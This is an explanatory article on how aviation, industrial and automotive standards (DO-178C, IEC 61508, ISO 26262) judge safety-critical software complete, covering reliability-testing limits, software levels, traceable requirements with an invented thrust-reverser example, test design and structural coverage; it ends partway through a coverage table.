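# Requirements-based testing and structural coverage in certified safety-critical software

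## How certification decides that safety-critical software is finished

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can injure or kill people, such as the code that moves an airliner's control surfaces, shuts down a chemical plant or applies a car's brakes. Companies that build it work to completion criteria, which are conditions set in advance for deciding when the work is finished. These criteria are broadly similar across industries. Developers write down each thing the software must do, link it to the code that does it and the tests that check it, and measure how much of the code those tests run. They must provide more of this evidence when a failure could do more harm. Civil aviation sets out its criteria in DO-178C, industrial control in the international standard IEC 61508, and the car industry in ISO 26262, which is derived from IEC 61508.

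None of the three standards defines software as finished when its measured failure rate is below some limit. This is odd in fields that set numerical limits on nearly everything else, and much of the standards' design follows from the absence of such a limit.

### Who approves the software, and against what

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certify aircraft, engines and propellers, and authorise articles of equipment such as display units. They do not certify software by itself. The software is one part of the case that the company seeking approval, called the applicant, has to make.

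RTCA, an American standards body whose committees bring together manufacturers, airlines and officials, publishes DO-178C, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, issues the equivalent text as ED-12C. The FAA's short circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), or AC 20-115D, recognises DO-178C as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of showing that software complies with the airworthiness regulations. Applicants need not use the circular, but those who do must follow it in every respect that applies. EASA's counterpart, *AMC 20-115D* (2017), also allows alternatives, provided they give an equivalent level of software safety and EASA approves them product by product. Equivalence is difficult to argue because DO-178C yields no single figure for safety that an alternative could match.

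The core of DO-178C is a set of numbered objectives, each a result the applicant must show with evidence. One objective is that tests cover every high-level requirement, and another is that the project's plans exist and are consistent with each other. The FAA distinguishes these objectives from the activities that can satisfy them and from the records that prove they were satisfied. An applicant should satisfy every objective that applies at the software's level, so extra work on one does not make up for a gap in another.

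The document has gone through four versions. The first dates from 1982 by most accounts, though RTCA's *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training* gives 1981, and it sorted software into critical, essential and non-essential. DO-178A followed in 1985 with Levels 1 to 3. According to *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), it required testing based on the structure of the code but did not define what kind or how much. DO-178B, from 1992, introduced Levels A to E and tables of objectives, which the standard still uses. Work on a successor began in December 2004. According to *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* (Pothon, 2012), the committee saw no need to make compliance harder and set out to modernise the text "without raising the bar". DO-178C appeared in December 2011, along with a separate document on software tools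 and supplements for newer programming techniques. The committee had also undertaken to write down the rationale for each objective. Pothon reports that this text came too late to settle the arguments over the core wording. It was published in a companion volume, DO-248C, after applicants had worked to DO-178B's objectives for nearly two decades.

DO-178B, an older version of the standard, is still acceptable in many cases, according to *Software and AEH Updates* (Ocker, 2023), a presentation by the manager of the FAA's avionics software unit. A company may use its DO-178B processes on a new project if, among other conditions, those processes have no known deficiencies and have already produced certified software at the same level or a higher one.

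### Requirements, tests and coverage

A requirement is a checkable statement of what the software must do. NASA's *Multi-condition Software Requirements*, a page of the agency's software engineering handbook, uses a requirement of this form: when the mode is standby and the status is either enabled or active, the software shall store the current time. High-level requirements come from the requirements for the whole system. Low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to code them without further information. A derived requirement comes from a design choice and does not trace directly to a requirement above it. For example, if the designers decide to keep the stored times in a buffer of 64 entries, a derived requirement must specify what happens at the 65th. Traceability is the set of recorded links between requirements, code, tests and results, which an engineer can follow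 in both directions.

A requirements-based test takes its inputs and expected result from the requirement, not the code. In the example, a tester sets the mode to standby and the status to enabled, runs the software, and checks that it stored the time.

In code, the requirement becomes an expression such as *A and (B or C)*. Each letter is a condition, a single true-or-false expression, and the whole expression is a decision. Requirements coverage measures the share of requirements that have adequate tests, and structural coverage measures how much of the code's structure those tests exercise. DO-178C uses three grades of structural coverage. Statement coverage requires every statement to run at least once. Decision coverage also requires every decision to come out both true and false. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) further requires each condition to change its decision's outcome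 on its own. The example has eight input combinations, but four well-chosen tests are enough for MC/DC.

Hayhurst and colleagues describe coverage as an exit criterion that defines how much testing is enough. They say the field relies on it because nobody had found an objective test measure of software quality, and the statistical methods that work for physical devices do not apply to software.

### Why a measured failure rate does not settle it

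Civil transport aircraft are usually required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, find this figure sensible. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about one chance in ten of suffering such a failure over a 30-year life, and each aircraft is likely to have many safety-critical systems. An obvious completion criterion would be to run the software until it has demonstrated the required failure rate.

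The arithmetic for the best possible case, a test with no failures at all, is short. Suppose the software, fed realistic inputs, fails at a constant average rate of *r* per hour. The probability that it runs for *T* hours without failing is then e^(−rT). The tester wants to rule out any rate of *p* or worse. If the true rate were exactly *p*, a clean run could still happen by luck, with probability e^(−pT), and for worse rates the luck would have to be greater. So the tester picks a small probability *a* of being fooled and runs long enough that e^(−pT) is no larger than *a*. Taking logarithms gives the shortest sufficient test:

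**T = −ln(a) / p**

After that many clean hours, the tester can claim with confidence 1 − a that the failure rate is below *p*. For one failure in a billion hours, *p* is 10⁻⁹. At 95% confidence, *a* is 0.05 and −ln(a) is about 3.0, so *T* is 3 billion hours, or roughly 342,000 years. At 99% confidence, it is about 525,000 years. Running 1,000 copies in parallel reduces the 95% figure to 342 years, provided that every copy gets realistic inputs and every output is checked reliably. If the program fails once and the tester leaves the fault in place, the 95% figure rises to about 4.7 billion hours. If a programmer repairs the fault, the result is a different program and, strictly speaking, the test must start again.

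Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA for a target ten times stricter, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight. That target implies a mean time to failure of 10¹⁰ hours, so waiting for one failure would take over 1.1 million years on one machine, or 114 years on ten thousand. Most of their paper explains why the ways around this problem fail.

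One way to avoid the long test is to extrapolate. Programs get more reliable as engineers remove bugs, so a model fitted to the early improvement might predict the final failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first bug was removed to 0.0008 after the sixth. For software that reads ten inputs a second, the flight target is 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. The fitted curve reaches that target after 23 bugs are removed, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs in the data, the figure ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates also depend on the model fitting perfectly at failure rates too low for anyone to check.

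Redundancy works well for hardware, but its benefit for software depends on whether different versions of a program fail independently. Suppose three teams each write a version, and a voter takes the majority output. If each version fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, two versions fail together about three times in 10¹² executions. At one execution a second, that gives roughly 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, from components whose failure rates an ordinary test could measure. Without independence, Butler and Finelli calculated that the same three versions could have a failure probability anywhere from zero to about one in a hundred over an hour. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that they failed together far more often than independence predicts. A better experiment could not establish independence for very reliable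 systems either. If versions fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing will most likely show no joint failure, and the experimenters will wrongly conclude that the versions are independent.

Littlewood and Strigini analyzed the problem in terms of degrees of belief. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for some number of hours without failure should give it even odds of surviving that long again. To give it even odds of surviving a billion hours, the observer must already have seen it run for a billion without failure. Strong prior beliefs would reduce the hours needed, but they would need justification, usually that a good process produced the software. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and there is no other evidence for it, the probability that it succeeds next time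 is (n+1)/(n+2). After ten successes out of ten, the next product still has a one in twelve chance of falling short. This result applies directly to DO-178C because compliance with it is mostly evidence about how a team worked, and in 1993 few methods had even ten documented successes at the level in question.

DO-178C gives no guidance on models that predict reliability from development data, on the ground that they "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed" (quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*). Many practitioners think the infeasibility results justify this, but Littlewood and Strigini, who produced some of those results, do not. In a 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they restate their objection to DO-178B. The aircraft needs a very low failure probability, nobody can prove that the software achieves it, and so certification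 relies on some other method that is not sufficient. In their view, an honest regulator would state how much confidence the evidence supports, even when the answer is embarrassing, and society could then decide whether to accept the risk. They also concede that fast, cheap simulation has eased the shortage of test hours since 1993. The doubt is now whether the test harness and the program that judges the outputs are correct.

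The impossibility of demonstrating reliability by testing applies to software that controls something continuously and must be extremely reliable. A protection system acts only when a plant leaves its safe range, so the relevant measure is its probability of failure per demand. Showing fewer than one failure in 1,000 demands at 95% confidence takes about 3,000 demands without a failure, or three weeks on a single test rig at ten minutes each. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that takes one input a day, and can be tested in a tenth of a second per input, would need only 1.3 years of testing to reach their target. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014), of the British defence laboratory Dstl, argues from such cases that a company which merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Ashmore also accepts that quantification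 will not be practical everywhere and is therefore unlikely to become an objective in a standard. That seems right for DO-178C, because most of its strictest applications need more reliability than testing can demonstrate. It is a weaker reason to leave quantification out of a standard that also covers shutdown systems.

### From a hazard to a software level

DO-178C has no target failure rate for software, so it requires more evidence when a failure could do more harm. The software level, from A (the strictest) to E, determines how much evidence is required.

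Before anyone writes the software that draws the artificial horizon on the pilots' main displays, safety engineers list the ways the function can fail and assess how each failure would affect the aircraft. If one display goes blank, the pilots notice and use another instrument, but their workload rises and the safety margin shrinks. If both main displays show a plausible but wrong horizon while the aircraft is in cloud, the pilots may follow it into a dive. The engineers classify that failure as catastrophic. The worst failure the software could cause determines its level, so this software is Level A. If a separately developed monitor would catch the wrong horizon, the guidance for whole systems allows some of the parts to carry a lower level.

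| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives in DO-178C | Of these, with independence | Requirements that tests must cover | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | High-level and low-level | Statement, decision and MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | High-level and low-level | Statement and decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | High-level and low-level | Statement |
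| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | High-level | None |
| E | No effect | 0 | 0 | None | None |

"With independence" means that someone other than the author of an item must check it. At Levels C and D, the few objectives that require independence all belong to quality assurance, which audits whether the team followed its plans. Only Levels A and B require independent verification of the software itself.

The largest increase in objectives is from Level D to Level C, which adds 36, including all those that concern low-level requirements and the structure of the code. Level A adds only two objectives to those of Level B. One is MC/DC, and the other concerns machine code that the compiler adds and that nobody can trace to the source. Level A also requires independence for twelve more objectives than Level B, but MC/DC is most of the difference in what the tests must achieve between Level A software, which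 could destroy an aircraft, and Level B software, which could seriously injure some of the people in it.

The software level required for a given failure effect is also a matter of policy. Ocker notes that the FAA allows Level C on the smallest classes of aircraft even where a failure would be catastrophic, so the software behind an artificial horizon in a light aeroplane may need neither decision coverage nor MC/DC.

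DO-178C does not support converting a software level into a failure rate. A catastrophic failure condition has a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour for the system as a whole, and hardware engineers use their components' failure rates to show that the system meets it. The calculation includes no failure rate for software, and Level A instead records that the team satisfied 71 objectives.

### IEC 61508 and its failure-rate bands

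IEC 61508 links rigour to numbers more closely. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) wrote it for safety functions across industry, such as closing a valve when the pressure gets too high, and other sectors have built their own standards on it. Approval differs from that in aviation because no single authority covers the whole field. Instead, an assessor judges whether the project complied, and how independent the assessor must be depends on what is at stake.

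The standard sets rigour by safety integrity level, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, with SIL 4 the strictest. Engineers choose the level by working out how much the safety function must reduce the risk. If a plant would over-pressurise once in ten years and the owners can tolerate a rupture once in 5,000 years, the function may fail on at most one demand in 500, which falls in SIL 2. Each level has one target failure band for functions that act rarely and another for functions that act often or continuously. Part 3 of the standard, on software, grades techniques by level, and one of its tables covers structural coverage. In that table, "R" means recommended, "HR" means highly recommended, and the coverage figure is always 100%.

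| SIL | Probability of failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Entry points | Statements | Branches | Conditions, MC/DC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | HR | R | R | R |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | HR | HR | R | R |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | HR | HR | HR | R |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | HR | HR | HR | HR |

The formula for failure-free testing shows which of these numbers engineers could check in practice. At 95% confidence, showing that an on-demand function meets the upper edge of SIL 4 takes about 30,000 demands without a failure, a long but feasible test. For continuous control, the upper edge of SIL 1 takes 34 years of failure-free running, and that of SIL 4 takes 34,000 years. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that Part 3 of IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating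 SIL 4 software, while Part 7 says how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability that way. Some owners ask for far higher reliability than the bands require. Littlewood and Strigini point to a proposed British nuclear reactor whose protection system was to fail on no more than one demand in a billion. The comparable figure for the Sizewell B reactor, twenty years earlier, had been one in ten million.

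The bands apply to the safety function, and engineers can calculate whether a design falls within them for wear and random breakdown in hardware. Software faults are present from the start rather than caused by wear, so Part 3 uses a separate measure, systematic capability, to express how well the development process guarded against them. IEC (2010) grades its "measures and techniques" by the systematic capability that the function needs. No published evidence shows that MC/DC and the other SIL 4 techniques produce the failure rate of 10⁻⁸ that appears beside them in the table. Littlewood and Strigini called it astonishing that people who depend on IEC 61508 still could not agree on what compliance with a given SIL entitles them to claim about a system's actual dependability.

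### Demanding results and recommending techniques

In the aviation standard, MC/DC is an objective at Level A. The applicant must show that it has been met or persuade the authority that an alternative is as good. In the industrial standard, MC/DC is a highly recommended technique at SIL 4. A team that omits it must explain why during safety planning and get the assessor's agreement, but the standard allows for this and includes an annex to guide such discussions. The aviation standard mostly states results, such as that the code complies with the low-level requirements, and leaves the method open, while the industrial standard mostly lists methods and leaves the team and the assessor to judge whether the selection is adequate.

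Both approaches have weaknesses. A list of techniques goes out of date, and a team can work through it without anyone asking what the techniques achieved on its product. Required results stay current longer, and Pothon records that the committee behind DO-178C deliberately kept its objectives independent of technology. But a required result is only as good as the evidence accepted for it, and several of aviation's look much like techniques. MC/DC is the clearest case, because the objective specifies a particular measurement rather than what it is supposed to indicate. The required results are also about the development work, such as tests covering the requirements and code matching the design, rather than the safety of the flight.

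ISO 26262 follows the industrial pattern. It grades car functions by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. For unit tests, it highly recommends branch coverage from ASIL B upwards. It highly recommends MC/DC only at ASIL D and recommends it at the lower levels.

NASA dropped the grading for its own projects. If the software is safety-critical, the team must perform MC/DC, with at least one more test than there are conditions, or request a waiver. NASA acknowledges in its handbook that some of these tests may be impossible in practice. In that case, the team lists the conditions and decisions it could not reach, and the responsible technical authority has to waive them. The rule is simple and hard to misread, but it makes the testing requirement depend heavily on whether the software counts as safety-critical.

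### Where the standards stand in December 2026

DO-178C is still the current text fifteen years after its publication, and the FAA lists AC 20-115D as active, but three related documents are due to change. At a meeting in December 2025, a joint committee of RTCA and EUROCAE delivered its plan for the coming years, and RTCA approved the work. RTCA's *Program Management Committee Meeting Summary* (2025) lists changes to DO-330, on the qualification of software tools; DO-331, the supplement on model-based development; and DO-248C, the companion volume that holds the rationale for the objectives. EUROCAE's *Aviation Software Standards* gives June 2029 as the target for the European versions of DO-330 and DO-248C, and June 2030 for that of DO-331. It lists no revision of the core text. The committee will keep monitoring the whole set, according to EUROCAE's *Report on plans for deliverables and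 future work* (2025), so a revision could still come, but the objectives and levels that took shape in 1992 will probably last into the 2030s. It is still unsettled how far off-the-shelf software, which its buyer did not develop under DO-178C, can be used at Levels A and B. When asked about this at the December meeting, the FAA's representative wanted to see the finished guidance, and how industry used it, before taking a position.

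IEC 61508 is closer to a new edition, though its second edition, from 2010, remains in force. The IEC put a draft of the third edition of Part 3 to a vote between February and May 2025 (IEC, 2025) and registered the final text for formal approval on 1 June 2026. Voting closed on 13 November, and the standard was still in development on 15 November. The 61508 Association, a British industry group that takes part in the revision, expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

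The new Part 3 keeps the approach of graded techniques. According to the summary in IEC (2026), it adds requirements on the tools that developers use and on regression testing, which means rerunning old tests after a change. It gathers the traceability requirements, previously spread across the project phases, into one table. It also distinguishes more clearly between the SIL that a function needs and the systematic capability that its software has achieved. The IEC also adds to Part 1 more detailed requirements on the competence of the people who do the work, and requirements on the independence of those who carry out safety assurance.

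## Writing traceable requirements and deriving tests from them

Most of the evidence that DO-178C calls for refers back to the requirements. Vague requirements lead to vague tests. If the requirements are wrong, software that does the wrong thing will pass its tests, and such errors have contributed to accidents.

### From the aircraft to the test result

Software engineers refine the system requirements allocated to software into high-level requirements and then low-level requirements, from which they write code. Testers then write test cases, which specify inputs and expected results, and test procedures, which give instructions for running the cases. The test results are the records of each run. Engineers can follow trace links from a failed test up to the aircraft function at risk, or from a changed system requirement down to the code and tests they need to recheck.

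The following example is invented. A thrust reverser redirects a jet engine's airflow forwards to slow the aircraft after landing. If it deploys in flight, the pilots may lose control. Software controls a lock on the reverser and may release it only if at least one main wheel signals ground contact (L for left, R for right) and the throttle is at idle (I). In the table, SYS marks a system requirement, HLR a high-level requirement and LLR a low-level requirement.

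| Label | Requirement | Traces up to | Code | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYS-1 | The reverser shall unlock when the aircraft is on the ground with the throttle at idle, and at no other time. | | | |
| SYS-2 | A detected failure of a wheel sensor shall not unlock the reverser. | | | |
| HLR-1 | The software shall unlock the reverser if L or R is true and I is true (lever angle from 0.0 to 2.0 degrees), and otherwise lock it. | SYS-1 | | 1–4, 8 |
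| HLR-2 | The lock command shall change within 100 ms of the change in wheel contact or lever angle that calls for it. | SYS-1 | | 5 |
| HLR-3 | The software shall treat a wheel sensor with invalid status as reporting no contact. | SYS-2 | | 6, 7 |
| LLR-1 | Every 20 ms, the software shall set the unlock command to (L or R) and I. | HLR-1, HLR-2 | *set_lock* | 1–3 |
| LLR-2 | I shall be true for lever angles from 0.0 to 2.0 degrees and false for any other value. | HLR-1 | *read_throttle* | 4, 8 |
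| LLR-3 | L or R shall be false while that sensor's status is invalid. | HLR-3 | *read_wheel* | 6, 7 |
| LLR-4 | While the status is valid, L or R shall change only after three successive readings agree. | None (derived) | *read_wheel* | 9 |

Tracing down from SYS-2 shows whether anyone forgot to implement it, and tracing up from *read_wheel* shows whether the function does anything that no one asked for. In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015), John Rushby found DO-178C unclear about the direction of tracing in one objective. Its title suggests tracing from the high-level requirements up to the system requirements, while the text beneath it suggests tracing down.

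### What makes a requirement verifiable

A requirement is verifiable when a tester can describe, without seeing the code, a result that would count as a failure. Suppose the first draft of HLR-1 had been "The reverser shall unlock promptly after a normal landing." No tester could fail the software against that sentence, because it sets no time limit, does not define "normal landing", and gives no rule for when the reverser must stay locked. HLR-1 and HLR-2 fix these problems by naming the signals, covering both outcomes and setting a 100 ms limit.

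The FAA's *Requirements Engineering Management Handbook* (Lempia and Miller, 2009) also sets conditions for the requirements as a group, using the example of a thermostat in an incubator for premature babies. The requirements are complete if they give every output a value in every state of the system. Where the value does not matter, the writer should mark it as unspecified. The requirements are consistent if they never give an output two different values in the same state. For example, the thermostat turns the heater on when the air is colder than the lower limit, and leaves the heater as it was when the air is anywhere from the lower limit to the upper limit. If the writer puts "less than or equal to" instead of "less than" in the first rule, the two rules conflict at exactly the lower limit, and a tester who never tries that temperature will miss the conflict.

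The handbook also recommends giving a reason with each number. For example, the heater must respond within six seconds because the air in a closed incubator warms or cools by at most 1°F a minute. In six seconds it can drift by only 0.1°F, which is the sensor's required accuracy. With the reason written down, a reviewer can check the number itself as well as whether the software meets it.

A requirement can also be too specific. Rushby describes a change to the Space Shuttle software that chose which three thrusters to fire. The engineers had reverse-engineered the system requirements from simulation code, so those requirements specified a triply nested loop. Many months into the review, they discovered that the Shuttle's old computers could not run the loop in the few milliseconds available. The high-level requirements still had to include the loop because the system requirements specified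 it.

DO-178C has seven objectives for checking high-level requirements. The requirements must comply with the system requirements, trace to them, be accurate and consistent, be verifiable, suit the target computer, follow the project's own standards, and use accurate algorithms. Not all of these objectives apply at every level. At Level D, tests must cover the high-level requirements, but the objective that those requirements be verifiable applies only from Level C upwards. When Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the argument implicit in DO-178C in *Explicate '78*, they had to assume that an agreed definition of an "accurate" requirement exists somewhere, because DO-178C does not give one.

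Requirements can be consistent and still omit something dangerous. Zrelli, Misson and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance*, followed the Level B objectives for software that steers a drone away from other aircraft. They translated its 16 high-level requirements into Alloy, a formal language with a tool that searches small cases for counterexamples. The tool found no major contradiction, but it found a scenario in which the software recognised a collision threat and made no manoeuvre. One requirement did not specify when a manoeuvre should begin, and another did not specify which of several threats took priority. The team rewrote both and added two derived requirements, after which the search found no counterexample. The search covered only cases with up to five objects of each kind, so it did not prove that no counterexample exists.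 The team found the gap only because someone had thought to check whether every threat leads to a manoeuvre.

### Why derived requirements go back to the safety engineers

LLR-4 in the reverser example is a derived requirement, because nothing in the system requirements calls for it. A wheel sensor can flicker as the tyre bounces at touchdown, so the designers made the software wait for three readings that agree. At one reading every 20 ms, this delays unlocking by up to 60 ms. If the aircraft bounces back into the air, the software also treats it as still on the ground for up to 60 ms.

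A programmer can judge whether the rule removes the flicker. The safety engineers know how fast the reverser deploys and what it does to the aircraft just above the runway, which determines whether 60 ms matters. DO-178C mainly covers whether the software correctly implements the system requirements, as Rushby explains, and relies on a separate safety process to establish that those requirements make the aircraft safe. The safety engineers did that work before LLR-4 existed, so the team must send derived requirements back to them so that they can accept the new behaviour or change the system requirements.

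Derived requirements are hard to recognise because a design choice often looks too small to mention. The FAA handbook advises flagging any choice that may affect safety or the system's visible behaviour. In the incubator, a separate status value indicates whether the temperature reading is valid. It starts as "invalid", so the software ignores the temperature until the first successful reading. If it started as "valid", the heater could act on a meaningless number after every restart.

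Safety engineers need to judge whether HLR-1 itself is safe. Aircraft often descend with the throttle at idle. If one wheel sensor wrongly reports contact during the descent and its status remains valid, the software will unlock the reverser in the air. HLR-3 does not prevent this, because it covers only failures that the system detects. No requirements-based test would fail either, because HLR-1 requires the software to unlock the reverser in this case.

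### Choosing the tests

DO-178C divides requirements-based tests into two kinds. Normal-range tests check that the software responds correctly to valid inputs and ordinary conditions. Robustness tests check its response to abnormal inputs and conditions, such as failed sensors, impossible values, interrupted start-ups and calculations that overrun their time slot.

| Test | Situation | Expected result | Kind |
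|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both wheels on the ground, throttle at idle (TTT) | Unlocks | Normal |
| 2 | Both wheels off the ground, throttle at idle (FFT) | Stays locked | Normal |
| 3 | Both wheels on the ground, throttle above idle (TTF) | Stays locked | Normal |
| 4 | Both wheels on the ground, lever at 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 degrees in separate runs | Unlocks, unlocks, stays locked | Normal |
| 5 | Both wheels touch down together at idle | Unlocks within 100 ms | Normal |
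| 6 | Left sensor reports contact with invalid status, right sensor reports none, throttle at idle | Stays locked | Robustness |
| 7 | Reverser unlocked on the ground, then both sensors' status becomes invalid | Locks | Robustness |
| 8 | Both wheels on the ground, lever angle reads −5.0 degrees | Stays locked | Robustness |
| 9 | Both wheels report contact for two readings and then none, throttle at idle | Stays locked | Normal |

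Testers cannot try every lever angle, so they divide the angles into equivalence classes, which are groups of inputs that the requirement treats alike. Angles from 0.0 to 2.0 degrees form one class, larger angles up to the lever's limit form another, and impossible readings such as −5.0 degrees form an invalid class. One value then represents its whole class. Programmers make many mistakes at the boundaries between classes, such as writing "less than" instead of "less than or equal to", so test 4 covers the boundary itself and a value on each side. NASA recommends this for any requirement with a numerical limit, plus a value from the middle when the requirement sets a range. The method assumes that the code treats all values in a class alike, so these tests will miss a special case that a programmer has added at 1.3 degrees.

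Time-dependent functions need tests that run over many cycles, such as tests 5 and 9. For software that moves between states, normal-range tests exercise each transition possible in normal operation, such as from locked to unlocked and back. Robustness tests are designed to provoke transitions that the requirements forbid.

The expected results must come from the requirements. Suppose the programmer writes *(L and R) and I* by mistake, so that the reverser unlocks only when both wheels are down. In a crosswind, an aircraft often lands on one wheel first. If a tester works out the expected result for that case from the code, it will be "stays locked", and the test will pass despite the mistake. HLR-1 requires the reverser to unlock in that case, so a test based on it will fail and expose the mistake.

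### Three places to run them

Low-level testing exercises one function or a small group of functions, often on an ordinary computer. It suits tests 4 and 8, because the tester can feed any lever angle directly into *read_throttle*. Software integration testing runs the functions together and can reveal faults in how they exchange data. If one function supplied the lever angle in tenths of a degree and *read_throttle* treated it as whole degrees, each could pass its own tests, but they would fail together. Hardware/software integration testing runs the program on the aircraft's computer or a close equivalent, where testers can find missed deadlines, mishandled interrupts and memory overflows. Test 5 should be run at this level, because a time measured on a desktop computer is a poor guide to the time on the aircraft's computer.

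If a test on the target computer also adequately covers a low-level requirement, the team can count it as a low-level test too, without repeating it. Counting a low-level test run elsewhere as a test on the target computer is riskier. Zrelli and colleagues report that their drone project met all the objectives for the requirements and design phases but did not fully implement the integration phase. Their evidence is therefore much stronger for the requirements and design than for the behaviour of the finished program on its hardware.

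### How trace links go wrong

The reverser example has seven software requirements, few enough to trace on one page, but real projects have far more. Systems-theoretic process analysis (*STPA*) is a method of finding hazards in how the parts of a system control one another. According to *A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements* (2025), it can produce up to a few thousand requirements for a helicopter operation, and engineers lack frameworks for managing and prioritising them.

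Most engineers write requirements in ordinary language, often alongside drawings. *Multimodal Requirements Traceability Link Recovery in Industrial Settings* (2026) cites an interview study that found natural language in 23 of 24 industrial projects and 12 practitioners using graphical elements. In the paper's industrial test sets, most links involve images, so a tool that reads only text would miss much of what an engineer has to trace.

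Niu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *TVR*, measured how inaccurate and incomplete one set of links had become. They examined a car project's requirements for fault codes, where engineers had linked 1,320 stakeholder requirements to 48 system requirements. Two of the researchers checked all 2,132 links and judged 219 of them invalid, about one in ten. They also used a language model to look for missing links, and people confirmed 429 of the 502 it proposed. Adding those to the 1,913 valid links gives 2,342 correct links, 18% of which were missing from the engineers' records. The true share could be higher, because people did not check the candidate pairs that the model rejected.

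The company's engineers gave two main causes. Sometimes a stakeholder requirement changed and nobody updated the system requirement below it, or a link remained after someone deleted or merged a requirement. Other times an engineer linked the wrong items or forgot a link. The engineers attributed these problems mainly to shortages of time and staff, although the company already spends several weeks a year checking links by hand. The figures come from one project, in which each system requirement covered dozens of similar messages, so they do not give a rate for aircraft software. The same causes would apply to any project that changes its requirements faster than it updates its records.

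One proposed remedy is to have fewer links. *SoK* (2026), a review of traceability research, advises teams to decide what each link is for before creating it and to remove links of little value, because useless links still cost money to maintain and contribute to decay. A team working to DO-178C has less freedom to remove links, since the standard's objectives require many of them even if nobody uses them. *ReqToCode* (2026) instead proposes building each requirement's identity into the program's types, so that the link is part of the code and cannot become out of date the way a link in a separate database can. Someone must still judge whether the code meets the current requirement.

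Flaws in requirements can make them easier to trace. *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches* (2026) draws on research into requirements that expose implementation details or spread one use case over several code files. These flaws bring the code's vocabulary into the requirements, which helps a tool recover the links. A requirement that only describes the code would be the easiest to trace, but its tests would have the same weakness as tests whose expected results are copied from the program.

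### Checking coverage of the requirements

When the tests are ready, the team carries out requirements coverage analysis, checking that every requirement has test cases and that those cases meet the criteria for normal-range and robustness testing. The first check relies mostly on the trace table, so it is only as reliable as the table's links. The second requires someone to read the tests. Hayhurst and colleagues stress that this analysis comes before any measurement of code coverage. A line of code that no test has run might be unnecessary, or it might implement a requirement that nobody has tested yet. Closing the gaps in the tests first makes an untested requirement a less likely explanation.

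Every software requirement in the reverser example has at least one test, but the nine tests give *set_lock* only three of the eight possible combinations of L, R and I: TTT, FFT and TTF. L and R are equal in all three, so all nine tests would pass even if the programmer had written *(L and R) and I*. The trace table would not reveal this problem. A careful reviewer should still object, because under DO-178C's guidance, normal-range tests should check the operators in a logical requirement.

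Coarse requirements make this kind of gap more likely. A tester working from SYS-1 would naturally choose tests 1 to 3, because it mentions only being on the ground and having the throttle at idle. NASA advises teams, where they can, to split requirements that combine several conditions. If one requirement had defined "on the ground" as L or R, and another had combined that with idle, the first would have needed its own tests, and a tester would probably have tried one wheel alone.

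This analysis cannot detect undocumented design choices. If the programmer had added the three-readings rule without writing LLR-4, there would be no requirement to test and no empty cell in the table. Hayhurst and colleagues give a simpler example, in which a program must report whether a traffic light is red. One programmer checks whether the red lamp is lit, and another checks for "not green and not yellow". Hayhurst and colleagues treat the two versions as equivalent, but that is true only when exactly one lamp is lit. If all the lamps fail, the second version reports red. Unless the requirement mentions this failure, even a complete set of tests for the requirement may not cover it.

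The software may also contain code that no requirement calls for. Suppose a developer left in a branch that unlocks the reverser whenever a test rig sends a special signal. Because no requirement describes the branch, no requirements-based test sends the signal, and the software passes every test. The drafters of DO-178B recognised that requirements-based testing could not rule out such unintended functions. According to an official clarification that Hayhurst and colleagues quote, the drafters added structural coverage analysis because it was a technically feasible way to look for them.

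## Measuring how much of the code the tests exercise

Once every requirement has adequate tests, engineers run those tests on a version of the program that records which parts of the code execute. Structural coverage analysis compares that record with the code to show what the tests missed. Hayhurst and colleagues warn against the common phrase "MC/DC testing" because coverage is a measure, not a way of writing tests. Tests written from the code to raise coverage do not meet DO-178B's objective. Code counts as exercised only if a test has executed it and compared its behaviour with the requirement it traces to.

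### What each criterion lets through

Suppose a requirement calls for *A or B*, and a tester wants to know whether the programmer wrote that. Two conditions have four combinations of values (TT, TF, FT and FF), and a decision can be true or false for each, so there are 16 possible decisions, 15 of them wrong. The table gives a small set of tests that satisfies each criterion, and the number of wrong decisions that would pass those tests.

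| Criterion | What must happen at least once | Example tests for *A or B* | Wrong decisions that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | Every statement runs | TT | 7, including *A and B* |
| Decision coverage | Every decision comes out true and false | TF, FF | 3, including *A* alone |
| Condition coverage | Every condition is true and false | TF, FT | 3, including "always true" |
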